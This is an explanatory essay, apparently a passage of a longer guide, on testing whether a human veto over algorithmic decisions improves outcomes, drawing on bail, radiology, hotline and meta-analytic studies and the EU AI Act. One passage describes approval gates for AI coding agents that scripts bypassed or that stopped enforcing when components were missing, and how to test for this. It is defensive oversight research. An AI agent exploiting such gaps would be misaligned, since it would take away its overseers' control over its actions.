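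Since 2023, researchers have also run experiments in which some of the AI advice was deliberately wrong. Doctors have generally done worse on those cases than they would have without advice. That is good evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show whether the advice does harm overall, because the researchers choose how often the AI errs. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points and right advice raises it by 5, the tool improves accuracy on average as long as less than a quarter of its advice is wrong.

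### Across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). If performance follows a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the results from the better one alone.

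The combination usually beat people working alone, but it rarely beat whichever of the two was better.

Combinations of people and AI did well where people outperformed the AI and badly where the AI was better. In one task, the AI alone identified fake reviews with 73% accuracy, and giving people the final decision made the result worse. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating something, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the researchers work.

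The first condition fits the bail study and the radiology experiment, where most people were less accurate than the software. It also fits the argument about extra knowledge. Someone who is better than the AI at a task probably also knows when the AI is wrong.

Some of the average loss may come from the optimizer's curse, since each study compares the team with whichever of the two scored higher.

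The experiments also resemble a veto only loosely. Most gave a person advice on a single case and let her substitute any answer she liked, which a veto doesn't allow. Nobody in these experiments approved a policy that would then act thousands of times. Most measures of accuracy count every mistake equally, however much harm it does. The searches ended in June 2023, before AI agents came into wide use.

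### Why some reviewers helped

| Reviewers | What they had that the software lacked | What they had to catch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call and the correct records | Scores with part of the history missing | Followed wrong scores less often than right ones |
| Most bail judges (Angelova and colleagues) | A few details in the court's report | Wrong forecasts of behaviour | Worse than the tool |
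| The best tenth of bail judges | The same details | The same | Better than the tool |
| Radiologists (Agarwal and colleagues) | Clinical history, in half of the conditions | Wrong or uncertain readings of an image they could also see | No average gain from the AI; a small gain from the history |
| Sentencing judges (Stevenson and Doleac) | Aims other than preventing crime | Wrong forecasts of reoffending | No detectable gain in safety |

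Access to extra information explains part of this pattern. The hotline workers had a source of information that the fault hadn't affected. The bail judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so they had little information that the tool lacked. But the best judges had the same report as the others, so results also depend on whether a person can tell useful details from merely striking ones.

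The kind of error probably matters even more, because reviewers should have a better chance of catching bad inputs than bad predictions. A worker can look up a missing criminal record, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will come to court, so a judge who disagrees with the tool's prediction has only her own forecast to set against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar line between diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the answer, and prognosis, where some uncertainty always remains.

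The studies also used different standards. The bail study compared judges' decisions with what defendants went on to do. The hotline study mainly compared workers' decisions with what the tool would have displayed without the fault, which is an easier standard to meet. The hotline workers might have done less well if they had also been judged against actual outcomes, and the contradictory accuracy figures from the same county don't settle whether they would have.

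Workload is the least certain of the three explanations, because none of these studies varied it. The hotline workers had time to open the records and the bail judges worked fast, which fits the idea that time helps. But the radiologists had no time limit, spent almost three minutes on each patient and still gained nothing on average from the AI. More time wouldn't have stopped them from counting the same evidence twice.

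Software that compared the tool's inputs with the stored records every night would also have found the zeros quickly, without rejecting any correct alarms. The county had no such check because nobody had foreseen the fault. Once a reviewer's overrides have revealed such a fault, the owner should automate the check so that the reviewer can look for others.

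## Testing a veto and deciding whether to keep it

The chain can't learn from court and hospital results whether its own buyer's veto works. It has to test her on its own proposals, and it should check that her decisions have any effect before measuring how good they are.

### Whether a refusal stops anything

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, is in control of her own actions, and wants to reduce the risk. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what they call a "pseudo-option". These four conditions come from philosophy, law and psychology rather than from an experiment, but they make a sensible checklist.

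In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) found that her own approval queue did not meet the first condition. The queue was meant to hold certain AI agents' commands until a person decided on them, but scripts bypassed it when components were missing. The system also assembled commands without validating them, so the command that ran might not have matched the one the person reviewed. Another of her safeguards stopped enforcing its rule whenever a program it needed was missing. A log of approvals and refusals can look normal during such failures. These cases come from one engineer, so they can't show how common the failures are.

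Her test deliberately breaks the gate in an isolated copy of the system. The tester removes each part the gate depends on, one at a time, and then refuses, changes or cancels an action, or lets the time run out. A refused action must not run by any route, and a changed one must go back for review. In the shop chain, the buyer could veto a dummy policy while staff check that the shops still receive the old rule. They would repeat this with the approval server switched off, and with a policy that the software revised after the buyer approved it.

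Veto by exception needs an extra check, because if the message to the buyer gets lost, the time limit passes and the policy runs without her having seen it. The time limit should therefore start only when the system confirms that she has received the proposal and its forecast.

The chain can check that the evidence reaches the buyer in time by comparing when each forecast arrived with when the orders went out. Jarmak also suggests asking reviewers to predict what an action will affect and to find the evidence for it before they see the answer. If the buyer can't say which shops a policy changes, she isn't ready to veto it.

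Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad decision through if they think they couldn't explain the override. If the chain wants written reasons, it should ask for them after approvals as well as vetoes.

### Planting faulty proposals

Once refusals work, the chain can measure the hit rate *h* by mixing faulty proposals with real ones and counting how many of the faulty ones the buyer vetoes. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the buyer approves a planted proposal, the system has to block it before it runs. The chain can measure the false-veto rate *f* by resubmitting old policies that did well, with the dates and shop names changed.

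Planting faults makes them more common than in ordinary work. If the chain adds one planted fault to every four real proposals, the harmful share rises from 20% to 36%, and a buyer who notices this will become more suspicious. Suppose she normally vetoes *h* = 70% of harmful proposals and *f* = 20% of good ones. In the textbook model with two bell curves, if she lowers her threshold as the theory recommends, she would veto 87% and 40% in the test. The chain would conclude that she catches more faults and blocks more good proposals than she does in ordinary work.

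Planting fewer faults avoids this but takes longer. If the chain planted a fault in one of every 20 proposals, it would need 19 years of weekly policies to plant 50. With single orders instead of policies, it might take a day. To test its buyer on whole policies, the chain will probably have to give her a stack of old ones in a separate session. She will know she is being tested and may try harder than usual.

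The choice of faults also affects the result. Staff tend to plant mistakes that both they and the buyer can easily imagine, such as an order with an extra zero, but a real harmful policy may look sensible in every detail. Old policies that lost money and policies trained on records with a realistic gap make better test cases. If the chain already uses an automatic cut-off, every planted fault should pass it.

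Testing can also change the buyer's behaviour. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's errors became better at spotting them later. This is a good reason to keep planting faults, especially if real ones are rare, but the hit rate may fall once planting stops. She might also dismiss a real problem as another test.

### What the vetoed policies would have done

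Planted faults don't show whether the buyer's real vetoes were right, because the policies she vetoed never ran. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, meaning that the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

One remedy is to run a random share of the vetoed proposals anyway. The chain doesn't have to sort these vetoes into right and wrong, because what the veto adds over running everything is

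$$-v\,\bar V_{\text{vetoed}} - c$$

Here *v* is the share of proposals the buyer vetoes, $\bar V_{\text{vetoed}}$ is the average value those proposals would have had, and *c* is the cost of review. In the shop example, the buyer vetoes 30% of proposals, which would have lost €8,667 a week on average. The veto therefore adds €2,600 before the cost of review, which matches the earlier calculation from *h* and *f*. If the vetoed proposals would have made money on average, her vetoes would be doing harm.

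The chain could run each vetoed policy in two randomly chosen shops for a week, which would cost about €350 on average. With the sales noise assumed earlier, it would need about 39 vetoed policies, or two and a half years of vetoes, to distinguish the average loss from zero.

Running vetoed proposals as a test is acceptable only where the harm would be small and reversible. The chain should define "low-risk" in advance and use a random number generator to choose which low-risk proposals to run, because otherwise it will tend to pick the ones it already thinks were fine. The results apply only to low-risk vetoes. For the others, the chain can estimate the veto's value twice, first assuming they were all right and then assuming they were all wrong, and see whether the decision to keep the veto changes.

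Another remedy is to randomise whether review happens at all. Suppose the chain sends a random half of 1,000 orders to the buyer and runs the rest without her:

| | Harmful orders that ran | Beneficial orders that ran |
|---|---|---|
| 500 without review | 100 | 400 |
| 500 with review | 30 | 320 |

Because the groups were chosen at random, the reviewed group probably also began with about 100 harmful and 400 beneficial orders. The buyer must then have stopped about 70 harmful and 80 beneficial orders, which gives *h* = 70% and *f* = 20% even though no vetoed order ran. Comparing the two groups' total earnings would also include the cost of delay.

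This design suits a chain with thousands of orders, but not one with a single policy a week. The buyer would have approved most proposals anyway, so they add noise but no information about her vetoes. The test would need about 820 weekly policies to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of €2,600 a week.

### Comparing the person, the algorithm and both

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether a risk tool helped a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether to set cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation from the tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people based on their age and criminal history.

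They couldn't see how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But with random assignment, both groups contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If showing the recommendation leads to more of these people getting a signature bond, it must reduce needless cash bail by the same amount. The change in the judge's error is therefore

$$\Delta R = \Delta\Pr(\text{bond, misconduct}) - \ell\,\Delta\Pr(\text{bond, no misconduct})$$

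where Δ is the difference between the groups with and without the recommendation, and *ℓ* is how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a signature bond that ends in misconduct. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people in each group, the recommendation raises the number who get a bond and behave well from 600 to 625, and lowers the number who get one and then misbehave from 100 to 95. The judge has then made 25 fewer needless bail decisions and 5 fewer mistaken releases, although the total number of needless bail decisions remains unknown.

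The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants about the recommendation. The method also assumes that one case doesn't influence the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

In interim data on 1,891 cases, the recommendation didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still disagreed in about a quarter of cases.

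The algorithm did not decide alone for any group in the experiment, so its performance can't be calculated exactly. If it recommends a bond for someone the judge gave cash bail, the outcome of that recommendation is unknown. The researchers assumed the best outcome for all such people, then the worst, to get a range for the algorithm's error. Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm alone clearly would have set more needless cash bail than the judge did. On violent crime, it also would have made significantly more mistakes overall.

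Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than a risk tool, which seems to contradict the Wisconsin result, but they compared judges and tool at the same release rate. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge set it for about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent offence, so if both kinds of mistake count equally, a stricter rule will nearly always look worse on that measure. The Wisconsin result is therefore good evidence against following that tool's recommendations as they stand, but weaker evidence that the judge was better at identifying the riskier defendants.

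The experiment randomised what the judge saw. A chain could use the same design to test whether showing the buyer a forecast improves her vetoes. To test whether she should review proposals at all, the chain would have to randomise which proposals she reviews.

### Whether the reviewer knows anything extra

A reviewer can beat the best automatic rule only with information that the rule lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe a test for such information:

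1. Find pairs of cases in which all the algorithm's inputs are the same, or nearly so.
2. Count how many of the expert's decisions on these cases were wrong.
3. Swap the expert's two decisions in a random half of the pairs and count again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the expert uses only information the algorithm also has, the swaps should make no difference on average. If her real decisions beat nearly all the shuffled ones, she must be using information the algorithm lacks.

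They tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard score estimates from nine characteristics whether such a patient needs hospital care, and the doctors decided whom to admit. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the outcome worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. If the doctors had used no information beyond those inputs, the split should have been roughly even. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

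The doctors were nevertheless less accurate than a simple cut-off on the score. They classified 55% of patients correctly and caught 99% of those who needed care, while the cut-off classified 60% correctly and caught 98%. A reviewer who passes the test knows something useful, but her other mistakes may outweigh that benefit, so passing isn't enough to justify a veto.

The test doesn't cover decisions that affect the outcome, which is a serious limitation here. A pair of policies is informative only if the buyer vetoed one and allowed the other, but the vetoed policy never runs, so it has no outcome. (The hospital could at least see whether patients sent home came back.) The chain can get around this by recording the buyer's opinion of low-risk policies, running a random sample of them regardless of her opinion, and then pairing policies with the same forecast.

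If she passes, the next step is to find out where her knowledge helps. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use experts only to distinguish cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. The algorithms often did better on average, but human judgement improved predictions for particular cases, which the researchers could identify beforehand. For the chain, these might be orders for new shops or for products without a sales history.

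### How large the test has to be

Suppose the buyer vetoes 35 of 50 planted faults. Her measured hit rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If she also vetoes 10 of 50 sound proposals, the interval for *f* runs from about 11% to 33%. Whether this is precise enough depends on the alternative to her veto:

| Comparison, before the cost of review | Measured gain per week | 95% interval |
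|---|---|---|
| Buyer against running everything | €2,600 | €1,400 to €3,800 |
| Buyer reviewing what passes the cut-off, against the cut-off alone | €240 | −€600 to €1,100 |

All 100 test proposals in the second row passed the cut-off. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the share of harmful proposals and in the average gains and losses, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The test shows that the buyer is better than no check, as long as a review costs less than €1,400, but it's far too small to show that she improves on the cut-off. Narrowing that interval enough to distinguish €240 from zero would take about 630 faulty and 630 sound proposals. Most of the uncertainty comes from *f*, because only a tenth of the proposals that pass the cut-off are harmful and each mistaken veto costs €10,000.

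Sometimes the test result barely affects the decision. If only 2% of all proposals are harmful and she vetoes 20% of the sound ones, her veto loses about €1,500 a week before counting its cost, whether her true hit rate is 56% or 81%. The chain should run this calculation before planting any test proposals. If every plausible hit rate leads to the same decision, it can skip the test and measure *f* instead.

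### Keeping, narrowing or ending the veto

The chain should write down its rules before it sees the results, since the buyer, her manager and the software team may all have a stake in the answer. "Gain" here means the improvement over the best automatic rule, after the cost of review:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A refused policy still runs, or the evidence arrives too late | Repair the gate, and hold risky policies until it works |
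| The whole interval for the gain is above zero | Keep the veto |
| The gain is above zero for only one kind of proposal | Narrow the veto to that kind, then test it on new proposals |
| Her opinion predicts results, but her vetoes don't pay | Add her opinion to the estimate and let the cut-off decide |
| The whole interval is below zero | End the veto |
| The interval includes zero | Keep testing until a date set in advance, then use the cheaper arrangement |

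If a single policy could bankrupt the chain, the chain cannot practically plant enough faults to learn how often the buyer would stop one like it. The chain could still keep a narrow veto for policies that might cause such a loss, and limit the damage in other ways, such as capping total spending.

A decision to keep the veto should also expire. The chain needs to test the veto again when the software changes substantially, a new buyer takes over or harmful proposals become much rarer.

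### What the law asks for

In some fields, the owner isn't free to drop human control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

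The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. It would cover software that ranks the chain's job applicants, but not software that orders food for its shops. Human involvement, such as adding a reviewer, doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026.

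These duties don't apply yet. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. Standalone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

The delay was partly meant to leave time to develop technical standards, which should turn the Act's broad aims into specific steps that a company can follow. This work was still under way in November 2026, when the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about it (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

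The Act doesn't set a minimum hit rate, but Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" as requiring some minimum level of effectiveness, so oversight must be able to reduce the risk. On that reading, an approval button that nobody uses well wouldn't be enough. A company that has measured *h* and *f* would at least have evidence to show a regulator.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He compared what 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world require of people with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggested that people can't reliably do what the policies require. He thinks the policies may even do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to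 the front-line worker who approved its output.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, including evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is better placed to run a test than the people affected by its decisions.

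The main objection to requiring such a test is that the current way of deciding usually hasn't passed one either. If an agency has to keep unaided human decisions until it can prove that oversight works, people may be harmed by mistakes that the algorithm would have avoided. Some evidence, especially about rare harms, also emerges only once the system is in use. A limited trial with randomised review would answer part of this objection, because it produces evidence before the agency commits itself.

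### A veto for the sake of accountability

Some people would keep a human veto even if it didn't make decisions more accurate. Imai, one of the researchers behind the Wisconsin experiment, notes in slides for a 2025 talk that we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable. Green describes a related argument that a government should respond to each person's circumstances, which fixed rules can't fully anticipate. He also cites the concern that people subject to automated decisions often get no notice and no real chance to challenge them.

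These are serious reasons, but they support only a veto that the reviewer can actually use. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible only if she can affect the outcome, knows enough about it and controls her own actions. If a reviewer has four seconds per case and can't see the evidence, naming her as responsible gives the public someone to blame without giving anyone control. Jarmak proposes giving the role the authority, information, tools and time it lacks, or moving the responsibility to whoever has them.

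The owner should also state what losses or harms the veto causes and who bears them. A chain can choose to lose €1,500 a week so that a person approves every policy. If a court keeps a veto that makes its decisions less accurate, the harm falls on defendants who are detained needlessly and on victims of preventable crimes.

An appeal after the decision may protect people better than a veto before it. A rejected loan applicant can point out that the bank has confused her with someone else, a mistake that a reviewer who sees only the file may never notice. If the bank can reverse the decision quickly, an appeal gives her a hearing without slowing down every other case. But someone in jail loses days before a court hears the appeal, so the case for a human veto is strongest when the decision does irreversible harm.
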